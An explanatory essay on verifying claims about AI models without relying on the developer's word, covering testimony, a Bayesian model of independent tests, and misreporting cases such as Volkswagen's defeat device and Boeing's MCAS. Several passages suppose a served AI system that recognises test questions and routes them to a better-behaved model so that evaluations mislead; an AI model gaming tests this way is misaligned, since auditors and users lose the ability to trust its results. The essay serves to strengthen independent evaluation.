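# Trusting an AI model without trusting the company that trained it

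## What is the difference between trusting a model and trusting the company that made it?

An artificial intelligence (AI) model is software that learns its task from examples rather than following hand-written rules. Language models, the most widely used kind, answer questions, draft documents and carry out work on a computer. Most people who use one have never examined how it behaves and rely on what its developer, the company or laboratory that trained it, has published about it. Because developers have something to sell, auditors, security researchers and regulators look for evidence about a model that would hold up even if the developer were lying. Their methods include independent tests, inspection of a model's internals, outside audits and cryptographic proofs about training. Judging these methods requires distinguishing confidence in a model from trust in the company behind it, which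 people often blur when they talk about "trusting AI".

Suppose a hospital wants a language model to summarise patients' records for doctors coming on shift, and picks one whose developer reports that it passed its safety tests. The hospital knows first-hand what the model costs and how its summaries read during a trial on one ward. It relies on the developer for what it knows about the model's rare errors, how it handles unusual patients, and the safety tests.

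In September 2024 the Texas Attorney General announced a settlement with Pieces Technologies, whose software drafts summaries of inpatients' records and whose customers included at least four Texas hospitals. The company had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" (hallucinations are statements that a model makes up) of less than 1 per 100,000, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. The attorney general's office alleged that such figures were "likely inaccurate". Pieces disputed this in a statement that Steve Alder printed in The HIPAA Journal, saying that the agreement didn't mention safety and that no industry-wide scale existed for classifying such errors. Because the two sides settled, no court decided whether the allegation was true.

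The hospitals would have struggled to check the figure themselves. If the rate is per summary, a hospital would have to read about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors to be 95% confident that the true rate was below 1 in 100,000. The company was much better placed to count errors because it had by then produced more than 5.4 million summaries across its clients.

Hospitals do run their own checks. ASTP, the US government's health-technology office, found that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI in 2024, mostly to forecast the course of inpatients' illnesses. Healthcare Dive reported from the same survey that 82% of those hospitals evaluated the tools' accuracy and 79% monitored or evaluated them after installation, though fewer did so for all or most of their models. A forecast is easier to check than a summary because later events show whether it was right.

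### What the hospital is buying

A model consists mainly of its weights, a very large set of numbers that determine how it responds to any input. Training sets these numbers. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science of general-purpose AI, developers collect and clean data, then "pre-train" the model on billions or trillions of examples. When the model makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve its performance. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model with broad knowledge but little specialisation.

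Later training, or post-training, shapes how the model uses that knowledge. Developers train it further on chosen examples, such as radiological images for a medical product. They also use reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. They typically alternate between training and testing until the results meet their specification. If a model "passed its safety tests", the developer may therefore have kept training it until it passed. The result can be true and still be weak evidence about situations the tests left out.

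No one in this process writes down what the model will do with a given patient. Even the developer, which has the weights, has to learn how the model behaves largely by trying it out.

The hospital uses a served model, which is the weights plus whatever the company running them has put around them. The company usually adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's words. It may also add filters that block certain inputs or outputs, and tools such as web search. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates the difference between a model and a system with GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat interface and other components. Developers also keep updating what they serve, often by training the model further, so the product that a hospital tried in January may behave differently in June under the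 same name.

A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and it changes if any part of the file changes. A hospital that downloaded a model's weights could compute the file's hash and compare it with the hash of the file that an outside laboratory had tested. A match would show that the two files were the same, but not whether the model was any good. A hospital that uses the model over the internet can't make this comparison because it has no file to hash.

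What an outsider can find out also depends on access. Black-box access only lets a person send a model inputs and read its outputs, while white-box access lets them inspect the weights and internal computation. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) adds "outside-the-box" access to the training data, the documentation and the developer's internal test results. It argues that white-box access lets auditors mount stronger attacks on a model and interpret it more thoroughly. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum an auditor should accept, because it yields concrete evidence about the specific system under audit.

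Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, goes further and argues that the ability to run a model at will is both necessary and sufficient for judging whether to trust it. Shen reasons that judging a model means predicting its behaviour on the tasks that matter, and that someone who can run it on any task or data can gather the evidence to do so. Shen concedes that this may take enormous effort in practice, which considerably narrows the disagreement with Bucknall and Chan. But the argument also treats a model as a fixed function that always returns the same output for the same input, and a developer can alter a served model overnight. Shen also assigns a lower level of access to a researcher who uses a closed model through a rate-limited web app than to someone who can run the model at will. Our hospital would often have only that lower level of access.

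### Why behaviour on record is not enough

The hospital needs to know how the model would handle patients it has not yet encountered. Philosophers call this kind of property a disposition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) opens with the usual example, a glass that is disposed to shatter when struck. The glass has this disposition even if nobody ever strikes it. A model's disposition is what it would do in the situations it could encounter, including those nobody has tested.

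Defining a disposition by a simple conditional, such as that a thing is fragile if it would break when struck, runs into counterexamples. David Lewis (1997), in *Finkish Dispositions*, called this analysis "Simple indeed – but false" and credited the refutation to C. B. Martin. Martin's counterexample is a dead electrical wire attached to a device that makes the wire live whenever a conductor is about to touch it. Anyone who tests the wire finds it live, even though it is dead the rest of the time. Another counterexample is a fragile glass in packing material, which would not break if struck because the packing absorbs the blow.

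Both have rough counterparts in served models. A filter works like the packing because it can keep a harmful answer from reaching the user without changing the weights that produced the answer. A service that recognised test questions and sent them to a better-behaved model would work like Martin's device. Some philosophers reply that the packed glass is not disposed to break when struck, only to break when struck without its packing. On either view, a hospital has to ask whether a claim about safety concerns the weights or the whole served system, since the developer can remove a filter far more easily than it can retrain a model.

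Even when nothing masks an AI's past behaviour, that behaviour may not be enough to predict what the AI will do in future. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) prove this in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* for an AI that chooses whatever action it expects to work best. In their medical example, an AI chooses between treatments A and B for a disease that blood pressure also affects. It has learned that A succeeds for exactly 40% of patients and B for exactly 60%. The hospital then starts using the AI for patients who take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at one level. The AI's past behaviour doesn't determine which treatment it will choose for these patients.

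An observer with unlimited records of the original patients could not tell which internal picture of the disease the AI had. Bellot and colleagues describe two different pictures it might have acquired. Both give the same observable frequencies among the original patients, including how often each combination of blood pressure and outcome occurs, but they differ for patients on the second drug. In one picture, B works for 80% of these patients and A for 20%, so the AI chooses B. In the other, A works for 80% and B for 40%, so it chooses A.

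In this example, the record does narrow the range of B's expected advantage over A, from between −1 and 1 to between −0.4 and 0.8. The range usually narrows more when the new condition was already common among the old cases, and sometimes it narrows enough to rule out an action. So a hospital learns more from a trial on patients like its own than from a larger trial on different patients.

The evidence on how much this matters for real language models is mixed. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) pushed six families of language models towards or away from particular tendencies and measured the shift. Estimates from one benchmark predicted behaviour on held-out tasks. That is encouraging, though the researchers had induced the tendencies themselves and knew what to look for. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*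 (2026) argues, by contrast, that we cannot assume complex AI agents' behaviour in some situations will carry over to others. Safety is especially hard to estimate from a sample, because a few serious deviations can outweigh a great deal of good conduct. If a model summarises 10,000 patient records well but leaves a fatal allergy out of one, its good average will not reassure the hospital.

### Relying on a thing and trusting a person

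In *Trust and Antitrust*, the philosopher Annette Baier (1986) distinguished trust from mere reliance. Trusting someone means depending on their good will, accepting that they could do harm but not expecting them to, while relying on something only means counting on its regularity. Kant's neighbours relied on his regular walks to time their day. If he had slept in, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down. Reliance can also outlast trust. After a poisoning, customers may keep buying from a shop because they count on the shopkeeper's wish for profit or on other people's fear of the security guards.

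On this account, the hospital relies on the model and may trust the developer. It can also rely on the developer without trusting it, by counting on the company's fear of lawsuits or lost sales. That is reasonable, but such fear deters false reports only to the extent that someone is likely to detect them.

Shen makes a similar distinction for AI. Human-AI trust concerns how a tool performs. "Human-AI-human" trust arises when someone else uses the tool, and Shen divides it into three problems. Each of the two people has to judge the AI, often from different evidence, and they have to judge each other. Shen compares this to nuclear weapons. A nation may be quite sure that a rival's missiles work as advertised but have no confidence in how the rival will use them.

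Trust in a model is hard to separate from trust in the company that made it because most evidence about the model comes from the company. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020) distinguish intrinsic trust, which comes from understanding a model's reasoning and finding it sound, from extrinsic trust, which comes from observing its behaviour. They write that extrinsic trust is "in essence, trust in the evaluation scheme". It can rest on test sets, data from real use or an expert's opinion. They note that believing the expert is a matter of trust between people. A hospital that accepts a developer's test report is relying on the developer as its expert.

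They also give a test for whether trust is warranted, which is to ask whether the user's trust would change if the model were made worse. If it would, the model's real quality is among the causes of that trust. Trust that comes from an attractive interface would not change, so it is unwarranted even if the model happens to be good. If the hospital's model had been worse, the hospital's confidence would have dropped only if the developer had noticed the fault and reported it. A common-sense version of the same standard is that warranted confidence is proportionate to the evidence a person has. By either standard, the hospital's grounds for believing the developer limit how much confidence in the model is warranted, unless it has evidence from elsewhere (this limit can be stated exactly using probability theory).

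### Honesty, competence and constancy

Trust in a developer depends on more than its honesty. Shen cites an influential account of trust between people that divides it into ability, benevolence, integrity and predictability. A hospital buying a model mainly needs to know whether the developer is honest, competent and consistent. An honest developer reports what it found, including results it would rather not have found. A competent one is good at both training and testing the model, and a consistent one does not change the product unannounced. Benevolence matters less, because a developer that cares only about its profits can still have all three qualities.

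Constancy is easy to overlook because a developer can fail at it with the best intentions. Baier gives the example of a babysitter who decides the nursery would look better purple and starts painting it. She means well, but she is untrustworthy as a babysitter because nobody put her in charge of the walls. A developer does much the same to the hospital when it improves its model for most customers and, in doing so, changes how the model abbreviates drug names.

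Honesty and good behaviour are separate matters too, as the combinations show.

| | The model behaves well | The model behaves badly |
|---|---|---|
| **The developer is honest** | The developer tested the model, found no serious fault and reported so. | The developer's tests missed a fault, and it reported a pass in good faith. |
| **The developer is dishonest** | The developer exaggerated its testing, but the model happens to be sound. | The developer found the fault and concealed it. |

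In all four cases, the hospital may read the same sentence, that the model passed its safety tests. Proof that the developer was honest would rule out the bottom row, but the hospital would still be exposed to faults that nobody has noticed. If the hospital had proof that the developer lied, it would know that it lacked evidence of the model's safety, but not that the model was bad.

### Where the developer's word comes in

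Between the start of training and the text on a doctor's screen, there are four links at which users ordinarily take the developer's word.

1. What went into training. The developer chooses the data and decides which outputs to reward. Outsiders can hardly repeat the process to check, since developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists the lack of public information about how developers build their systems among the main gaps in the evidence.
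2. What the tests found. The developer usually picks the tests, runs them and scores the answers. Scoring alone leaves plenty of room for judgement, as the argument over what counted as a severe error in Texas shows.
3. Which results the developer published. Every figure in a report can be accurate while the worst ones stay in a drawer.
4. Which model is being served. The tests may have involved different weights, a different system prompt or stricter filters than those the hospital gets, and an update may have followed.

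Honesty matters at every link, competence matters most in training and testing, and constancy matters most in serving the model. A verifier, meaning anyone who checks a claim about a model without taking the developer's word for it, can check one link without checking the others. Even if an outside laboratory tested a model thoroughly and published its full results, the hospital would still need some reason to think that the same model was answering its doctors.

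## When does evidence about a model stop depending on its maker's word?

Philosophers use "testimony" for anything people learn by being told, whether by a witness in court or by a neighbour. A developer's safety report is testimony in this sense, and so is an outside laboratory's. Philosophers disagree about what entitles a listener to believe testimony, and their answers bear on how far a hospital should believe a developer.

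People believe many things without having the evidence for them. In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) lists some of his own such beliefs, including that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car stalls because of its carburettor. He could have gathered the evidence for any one of them, but not for all. He argues that if a layperson has good reasons to think an expert has good reasons for a belief, then the layperson has good reasons to hold it too, even if they can't follow the expert's reasoning. Someone who insisted on working everything out alone would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs.

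Experts depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig's example is a particle-physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and one group spent about 60 more person-years analysing a third of it. Many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number. In *The Role of Trust in Knowledge* (1991), Hardwig went further and argued that researchers often have access to data and arguments only because they trust the colleagues who supply them.

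Hardwig allows that a layperson can reasonably refuse to defer to an expert who is lying or has an interest in the outcome. He thinks bias matters less among experts, because they can test each other's arguments and will detect it. But an AI developer has an interest in the outcome of its own safety tests, and outside experts usually can't repeat them without access to the model's weights or the internal results. His argument, though a good reason to believe physicists about particles, is therefore a much weaker reason to believe a company about its own product.

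### Belief by default

David Hume held that people believe reports because experience shows that reports usually match the facts. Philosophers call this view reductionism because it reduces testimony to ordinary inference from evidence. Anti-reductionists hold that a listener needs less evidence to believe a report. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* notes that C. A. J. Coady used both terms in 1973.

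Coady's book *Testimony* (1992) contains the best-known attack on Hume. Coady argues that if "experience" means what one person has observed, it is far too little to show that reports are usually true, since nobody has checked more than a small fraction of what they have heard. If it means humanity's shared experience, people know about that mostly through testimony, so the argument is circular. He adds that communication is possible only if many reports are true, because outsiders could never work out what words meant in a community whose reports bore no relation to the facts.

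Faulkner (1998), in *David Hume's Reductionist Epistemology of Testimony*, replies that critics have misunderstood Hume, whose reduction draws on what people know about human nature. But even if Coady is right, his conclusion is about testimony as a whole, and people could still communicate in English if every company exaggerated the safety of its products.

*Against Gullibility* (Fricker, 1994) argues that a listener needs grounds for trusting a particular speaker on a particular claim. Fricker rejects the idea that a listener may presume any speaker trustworthy unless there is strong evidence to the contrary. She agrees with Coady that nobody could justify all testimony at once without relying on some of it, but holds that nobody needs to, because a listener judging one claim can draw on everything else they know, including what other people have told them.

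Fricker defines a speaker as trustworthy about a claim if she makes it sincerely and is competent on the point, meaning that the claim would be true if she sincerely made it. The listener should judge both sincerity and competence by working out why the speaker made the claim. On everyday matters, such as what someone had for breakfast, the listener may assume competence as long as she stays alert for signs of trouble. She needs specific knowledge of the speaker's abilities on subjects that people often get wrong, and the rare failures of a language model are one such subject.

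The hospital learns little by asking why a developer announced that its model had passed its safety tests, since honest and dishonest developers may make the same announcement.

Another weakness of Fricker's account is that it relies on listeners to notice insincerity in a speaker's tone and manner. Experiments on lie detection suggest that people who watch for such signs are right about as often as people who believe everyone. A written safety report has no tone of voice, so its reader has even fewer signs to watch for.

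### Choosing between experts

Hardwig described a layperson's trust in experts as at least partly blind. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, objects that a listener who lacks an expert's reasons may still have grounds for thinking those reasons are good. He lists five sources of such grounds: the arguments rival experts give, the number of other experts who agree, the experts' credentials and ratings, their interests, and their track records.

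Goldman thinks track records may be the best of these, because a question only experts can answer today may be one anybody can answer later. Few people could say now whether Santa Fe will have a solar eclipse on a particular day in 2130, but anyone in the street there that day will be able to see whether an astronomer's prediction was right. A developer can build a record the same way, by publishing predictions about its models before customers use them. The record would grow slowly for faults as rare as those in the Texas dispute.

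In discussing interests, Goldman cites work by Friedberg and colleagues (1999) on studies of new cancer drugs. Among studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations, 38% had unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. This gap could have arisen without anyone lying, because companies may have chosen to study their more promising drugs. But someone who read only the companies' studies would have had too favourable a view of new cancer drugs.

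Agreement among experts is worth less than it seems if they copy one another. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Hearing from a thousand followers tells a listener nothing that the guru had not already told him. More generally, suppose that X has asserted a claim and Y then agrees. Y's agreement is extra evidence for the claim only if

P(Y agrees | X asserts it and it is true) > P(Y agrees | X asserts it and it is false).

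If the two probabilities are equal, Y is as likely to agree with X when the claim is false as when it is true, and Goldman calls Y a "non-discriminating reflector" of X. Y's agreement then adds no evidence, even if Y agrees with X only 40% of the time. A laboratory that certified a fixed share of the models it received, without examining any of them, would be in this position.

Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, doubts that outsiders can apply Goldman's criteria. Scientists rightly depend on each other, and how much they should do so varies by field, so it takes an expert to tell healthy deference from groupthink. Climate contrarians allege groupthink because most of their audience can't judge the charge. A well-coached debater also tends to outshine a genuine expert. Levy concludes that people use Goldman's criteria to extend their existing trust to new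 sources, and that the criteria are little help to anyone who starts out trusting the wrong sources.

Experts who influence each other through training and habits of thought may share blind spots. This is a serious problem for a hospital, which can't judge whether two safety researchers share one. It has a better chance of finding out who paid for a test, who chose the questions and whose computers ran the model, although it would need sources for those facts too.

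The philosopher Onora O'Neill, who gave the BBC's 2002 Reith Lectures, *A Question of Trust*, thinks people should worry less about how much trust there is and more about whether it goes to those who deserve it. Placing trust intelligently means judging whether someone is honest, competent and reliable in the matter at hand, and refusing trust if they are not. To do this, people need information they can check and sources they can question. She doubts that more disclosure is enough, because an organisation can publish a great deal and still deceive.

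A deceitful developer can imitate many of the signs of an honest one. It can publish long reports, answer questions politely and invite inspectors to see what it has prepared for them. So the hospital needs evidence that such a developer could not have arranged.

### A test of independence

Evidence about a model doesn't depend on the developer's honesty if the same model, with the same faults, would produce the same evidence whether or not the developer wanted to deceive. For example, if a hospital's own doctors compare a model's summaries with the original records, they will find the same errors whatever the developer intended. A developer's statement that its model has no faults fails this test, because a company that had found a fault would make the statement only if it were willing to deceive.

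When an outside laboratory sends questions to a model over the internet, the results are independent of the developer if the developer can't tell the laboratory's questions from other people's. A developer that can recognise them could route them to a better-behaved model, and the laboratory's honesty would not prevent this.

Useful evidence about a model must be independent of what the developer would like people to believe, and it must also vary with the model's quality. A coin toss meets only the first requirement. Jacovi and colleagues' test, whether a user's trust would change if the model were worse, covers the second.

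A developer's own admissions are a partial exception. A deceptive developer would be unlikely to publicly report a serious fault in its own product, so the hospital can take such a report almost at face value. It should be more careful with small admissions, which a deceptive developer might make to look candid.

### What a clean report is worth

An example with invented figures shows how much independence can matter. Suppose 10% of models have a serious fault, whether their developers are honest or not. Suppose also that 20% of developers are deceivers, who report "clean" whatever they find. The rest honestly report what they find, but they miss 10% of faults. They never report a fault in a sound model.

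In a hypothetical group of 1,000 models, 100 have a serious fault. Dishonest developers made 20 of these and report them all as clean. Honest developers made the other 80 and miss the fault in 8. That leaves 28 faulty models with clean reports, along with 900 sound ones, so a model with a clean report has a 28 in 928 chance of a serious fault, or about 3.0%. The report is worth having, since the chance was 10% without it.

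Adding an independent outside test that misses 20% of faults lowers the chance of a fault to about 0.6%, because the test catches most of the deceivers' faulty models and most of those that honest developers missed. If a deceiver can spoil the test, all 20 of the deceivers' faulty models pass and the chance falls only to about 2.3%.

| Evidence, all of it favourable | Deceivers' faulty models that pass | Honest developers' faulty models that pass | Chance of a serious fault |
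|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 80 | 10% |
| Developer's report | 20 | 8 | 3.0% |
| Report and one test that a deceiver can spoil | 20 | 1.6 | 2.3% |
| Report and a very large number of such tests | 20 | almost 0 | 2.2% |
| Report and one independent test | 4 | 1.6 | 0.6% |
| Report and two independent tests | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1% |

Adding tests that a deceiver can spoil removes only the honest developers' mistakes. The 20 faulty models from deceivers remain, so the chance of a fault can't fall below 20 in 920, or about 2.2%.

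The same reasoning gives a general formula. Let *p* be the chance of a serious fault before any evidence and *d* the chance that the developer is a deceiver. Let *m* be the chance that an honest developer misses a fault, *t* the chance that a test misses one, and *n* the number of tests that a deceiver can spoil. A faulty model gets a clean report and passes every test with probability

q = d + (1 − d) × m × tⁿ.

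A sound model always passes. By Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, the chance that a model with this record has a serious fault is

pq / (pq + 1 − p).

As *n* grows, tⁿ shrinks towards zero and *q* shrinks towards *d*. The chance of a fault therefore approaches a floor of

pd / (pd + 1 − p).

The floor is easier to understand as odds. The odds of a fault start at *p* to 1 − *p*, and spoilable evidence, however much there is, can at best multiply them by *d*. Here that takes them from 1 to 9 down to 1 to 45. Passing a single independent test that missed a share *d* of faults would multiply the odds by the same amount. So in this example one independent test, with no report from the developer, would lower the odds as much as an unlimited number of tests that a deceiver could spoil.

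Several assumptions lie behind these figures, and some of them matter a good deal.

- **Deceivers' models are as good as other people's.** This may be too kind, because a company with a fault to hide has more reason to deceive. In that case *d* should be the chance of deception among developers whose models are faulty. If half of them would deceive, the floor rises to about 5.3%.
- **A deceiver spoils every test.** The floor disappears if spoiling sometimes fails. If each attempt had a separate 10% chance of failing, ten such tests would bring the chance of a fault to just under 1%. Goldman reaches a similar result for experts, whose agreement counts for something even if they are only partly independent.
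- **Tests miss different faults.** Running the same test ten times may just miss the same fault ten times. Independent tests with a shared blind spot have a floor of their own.
- **Sound models always pass.** If honest developers' sound models sometimes fail a test by mistake, the floor still holds, but a very long run of perfect results becomes suspicious, because an honest developer would probably have had a false alarm by then.

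The formula doesn't set the value of *d*, but the record of misreporting in other industries provides some evidence for it. Lowering *d* lowers the floor almost in proportion, so if *d* were 0.1 instead of 0.2, the floor would be about 1.1%. Fines and whistleblower protection can lower *d*, which makes a developer's report more valuable even if nobody runs another test.

### Does anyone escape trust?

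An independent test still involves trust. The hospital trusts the laboratory that ran it, the laboratory trusts the makers of its computers and chips, and all of them trust somebody's statistics. If the hospital hires an auditor to check the laboratory, it has to trust the auditor. O'Neill accepts this in her lectures, where she argues that lengthening a chain of guarantees doesn't improve it unless it ends with a source people can trust. Hardwig likewise says that checking one expert by asking others only extends and refines a person's reliance on experts.

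The objection would be a good one against anyone who promised to do without trust altogether, but Fricker's argument about the single case applies here too. A hospital that doubts a developer's safety report can still rely on arithmetic, thermometers and medical textbooks while it looks for reasons to believe or disbelieve this company about this product.

The hospital can also move its trust to parties with other interests and divide it among them. Suppose an auditor runs the outside test, and has a 10% chance of going along with a deceiver but otherwise misses 20% of faults, as before. The chance of a serious fault is then about 0.8%, compared with 0.6% if the auditor were certain to be honest and 2.3% if a deceiver could always spoil the test. Replacing one party that might lie with another can therefore still reduce the risk substantially.

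If two such auditors each have a separate 10% chance of going along, the figure falls to about 0.2%. If one bribe or threat would sway both, it is about 0.3%. As the hospital adds more auditors, the chance of a fault keeps falling towards zero if they fail separately, but never drops below about 0.2% if they all fail together. In odds, that minimum is the original odds multiplied by *d* and by the chance that every auditor goes along with a deceiver.

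The objection is right that some trust always remains, but some places to put it are better than others. The hospital has to trust that several parties are not all colluding to deceive it, which is usually easier to believe than that a company is being frank about faults in a product it sells.

Whether evidence about a model is independent of its maker's word depends on choosing the right parties to check it. An insurer that would have to pay for a harmful mistake has a reason to look for faults. A rival developer has an even stronger reason, so its finding that a model is sound would be strong evidence, but its accusations would need checking. An auditor who hopes for more work from the developer has a reason to be lenient. Audits also differ in how much they accept on the company's word.

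Counting the parties can also mislead. Three laboratories that all rent their computers from the developer's main investor may amount to only one independent party. Goldman warns that people in the same field are very often influenced by the same third expert, even if they have never influenced each other.

### The programme of 2020

In April 2020, Miles Brundage, then at the AI developer OpenAI, Shahar Avin and dozens of co-authors from companies, universities and other organisations tried to turn such ideas into a practical programme in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*. Many developers had by then announced ethical principles, but outsiders had little way of knowing whether the developers followed them. Brundage and colleagues wanted developers to make "verifiable claims", meaning statements specific enough for others to bring evidence for or against them. These claims were meant to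 help users check a promise about privacy, regulators trace the causes of an accident, and developers confirm that their competitors were not cutting corners on safety.

"Toward Trustworthy AI Development" proposed work on ten mechanisms. Four concerned institutions: outside audits, red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), payments to people who report bias or safety problems, and shared records of AI incidents. Three concerned software: audit trails that record how developers built and used a system, methods for interpreting a model's decisions, and machine learning that protects private data. The last three were secure hardware, precise measurement of the computing power a project uses, and computing resources for academic researchers.

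A claim can be verifiable in this sense and still depend on the developer's honesty. If a company's own staff do the red teaming and the company decides what to publish, a dishonest company can hide the results. It can also leave incidents out of a shared record if reporting is voluntary. Outside audits can shift trust from the developer to the auditor, provided the auditor has enough access and does not depend on the company for its income. Giving academics computing power helps spread trust among more people, because more of them could check a claim.

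Secure hardware moves trust to whoever designs and makes the chips. In 2020, secure hardware was among the least developed of the proposals. Some ordinary processors already had protected areas that could prove which software they were running, but the specialised chips that developers use to train large models did not. Brundage and colleagues called for work to add such features.

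## How have companies in other industries misreported the safety of their products?

A developer's report that it found no problems with its model is weaker evidence the more often companies in its position would deceive. Such deception is better documented in older industries than in AI, because lawsuits and regulators have made many of those industries' internal documents public. The cases of Volkswagen, the makers of antidepressants, Boeing and the American cigarette companies show different ways people can come to think too highly of a product.

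### Volkswagen's diesel engines

From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States as "clean diesel". It told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which certifies new models, that the cars met the limits on nitrogen oxides (NOx), a group of air pollutants. The official test takes place on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn while the car stands still. The car must follow a fixed pattern of speeds, which is public so that anyone can repeat the test.

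In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement* of January 2017, Volkswagen admitted that it had known its diesel cars broke U.S. emissions limits. Managers realised in about 2006 that they could not design a diesel engine that met the new standard and sold well. Engineers instead wrote software that recognised the official test and switched the car to cleaner settings during it. When some engineers objected that autumn, the manager in charge of engine development told them to carry on and, in substance, not to get caught.

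American law calls such software a defeat device. *Defeat Devices in AI Systems* (2026) divides a defeat device into three elements: a way of recognising the test, a change in behaviour when the test is recognised, and a resulting gap between the test and ordinary use. In *How They Did It* (2017), Contag, Li and colleagues worked out how Volkswagen's software recognised the test. If a few temperatures and the air pressure were within broad limits when the engine started, the software started in its test settings. It then compared the distance travelled at each moment with up to seven pairs of curves, which enclosed the patterns of known tests. Once the distance fell outside every pair, the software switched to the dirtier road settings.

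This design could tolerate a car staying in test mode on the road, where it merely ran cleaner than Volkswagen intended, but a car that left test mode during a test would have exposed the scheme. However, parts began to fail in 2012, and engineers suspected that some cars were spending too long in test mode, which strained their exhaust systems. They made the software also check whether the steering wheel was being turned, since nobody turns it on a dynamometer. Volkswagen added this check to existing cars through a software update in about 2014, and told regulators that the update would improve the cars.

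Researchers exposed the scheme without setting out to find fraud. According to a timeline by CAFEE (2019), the International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit group, wanted to show European lawmakers that low-emission diesels were feasible. It paid CAFEE, an engine research centre at West Virginia University, to measure diesel cars sold in the United States. Slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016) put the award at about $69,000.

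Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014) fitted three cars with portable equipment to measure emissions and drove them around California for *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*. WVU Today (2015) identified two of the cars as Volkswagens. On the road, one emitted 15 to 35 times the NOx limit and the other 5 to 20 times. On a dynamometer in a state laboratory, the first emitted about half the limit and the second a little over a third. The road tests began with warm engines, so cold starts, which usually increase NOx emissions, could not explain the gap. The third car stayed within the limit on every route except a hilly one, so the portable equipment was probably not at fault.

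These results did not prove cheating. For more than a year after the report came out in May 2014, Volkswagen falsely blamed them on causes such as driving patterns and technical problems. Regulators ran more tests and threatened not to certify the 2016 models. In August 2015 an employee defied instructions and told California officials that some cars treated their exhaust differently on a dynamometer. Volkswagen admitted to the defeat device on 3 September, about nine years after its managers had approved it and more than two years after the road tests. The group had sold about 585,000 affected cars in the United States. In November it still denied that its 3-litre engines contained forbidden software, but its subsidiary Audi admitted 17 days later that they did.

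The state laboratory was honest and its dynamometer readings were accurate, but they were poor evidence. Volkswagen's software could detect the test, so more readings would have been just as favourable. A small change to the test might have helped. *Doping Tests for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) describes an experiment in which a driver followed the European test pattern but varied the speed by up to 14 km/h. The car emitted about 3.24 times as much NOx as in the standard test. Another variation of about the same size made little difference, so a tester would need to try several.

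Reading the software also worked, once people knew what to look for. Contag and colleagues examined software that Volkswagen supplied to repair shops and files that car-tuning enthusiasts traded online, and found a potential defeat device in 406 of 926 versions. They also found that the Fiat 500X cleaned its NOx trap less often once the engine had been running for 26 minutes and 40 seconds, about as long as an official test lasts. Fiat Chrysler had publicly denied that its diesel cars could detect laboratory tests. The timer worked without detecting a test, and the program that Contag and colleagues had written to find Volkswagen's curves was not designed to find timers.

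### Trials of antidepressants

In the medical journals of the early 2000s, antidepressants appeared to beat placebos in nearly every trial. Of 51 published trials of 12 such drugs, 48 (94%) reported a positive result. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared these articles with the files of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines. A company must register with the FDA every trial it intends to use to support an application and say in advance how it will measure success. Afterwards it must submit the results, including the raw data.

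The companies and the FDA therefore knew how all 74 trials had turned out. The FDA judged only 38 of them (51%) to be positive.

| FDA's judgement | Article agreed with the FDA | Article reported a positive result instead | No article | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 37 | – | 1 | 38 |
| Negative or questionable | 3 | 11 | 22 | 36 |

The 11 articles in the middle column covered trials that had failed on the measure the company had named in advance. Each article instead emphasised a favourable result, and nine of them left out the original measure.

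The drugs did work better than placebos on average, but the journals overstated the benefit by about a third. The average benefit was 0.41 standard deviations in the published articles and 0.31 in the FDA's data. The published benefit was larger for each of the 12 drugs.

Turner and colleagues found this out from FDA reviews that outsiders could get without a leak or a lawsuit. The FDA had put its reviews of the four newest drugs on its website, and other researchers had obtained the rest under the Freedom of Information Act. Even so, Turner and colleagues didn't publish the comparison until 20 years after the FDA approved Prozac, the first of the drugs.

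Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies and researchers had failed to submit unfavourable results or journals had rejected them. Either way, a doctor who relied on the journals would have been misled. A hospital that reads an AI developer's published test results could also be misled, because the results can be unrepresentative even if nobody intended to deceive.

### Boeing and its certifier

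Boeing presented the 737 MAX, which entered service in 2017, as an update of an aircraft that many pilots could already fly. It told airlines that these pilots would need only a short computer course and no simulator training. According to a 2020 report by the US House transportation committee, Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if simulator training became necessary.

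Boeing's 737 MAX had new software, called MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. Officials at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, believed that MCAS would act only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres. In a 2021 agreement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had learned in about November 2016 that MCAS could also act at low speeds, such as just after take-off. They did not tell the FAA officials who decided how much training pilots needed. Those officials removed MCAS from their report on training, and US airlines' manuals did not explain it.

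Two crashes that killed 346 people exposed the omission. A Lion Air flight crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, about two years after the two Boeing pilots had learned of the change, and an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed less than five months later. Flight data showed that MCAS had repeatedly pushed the nose down after a faulty sensor reading.

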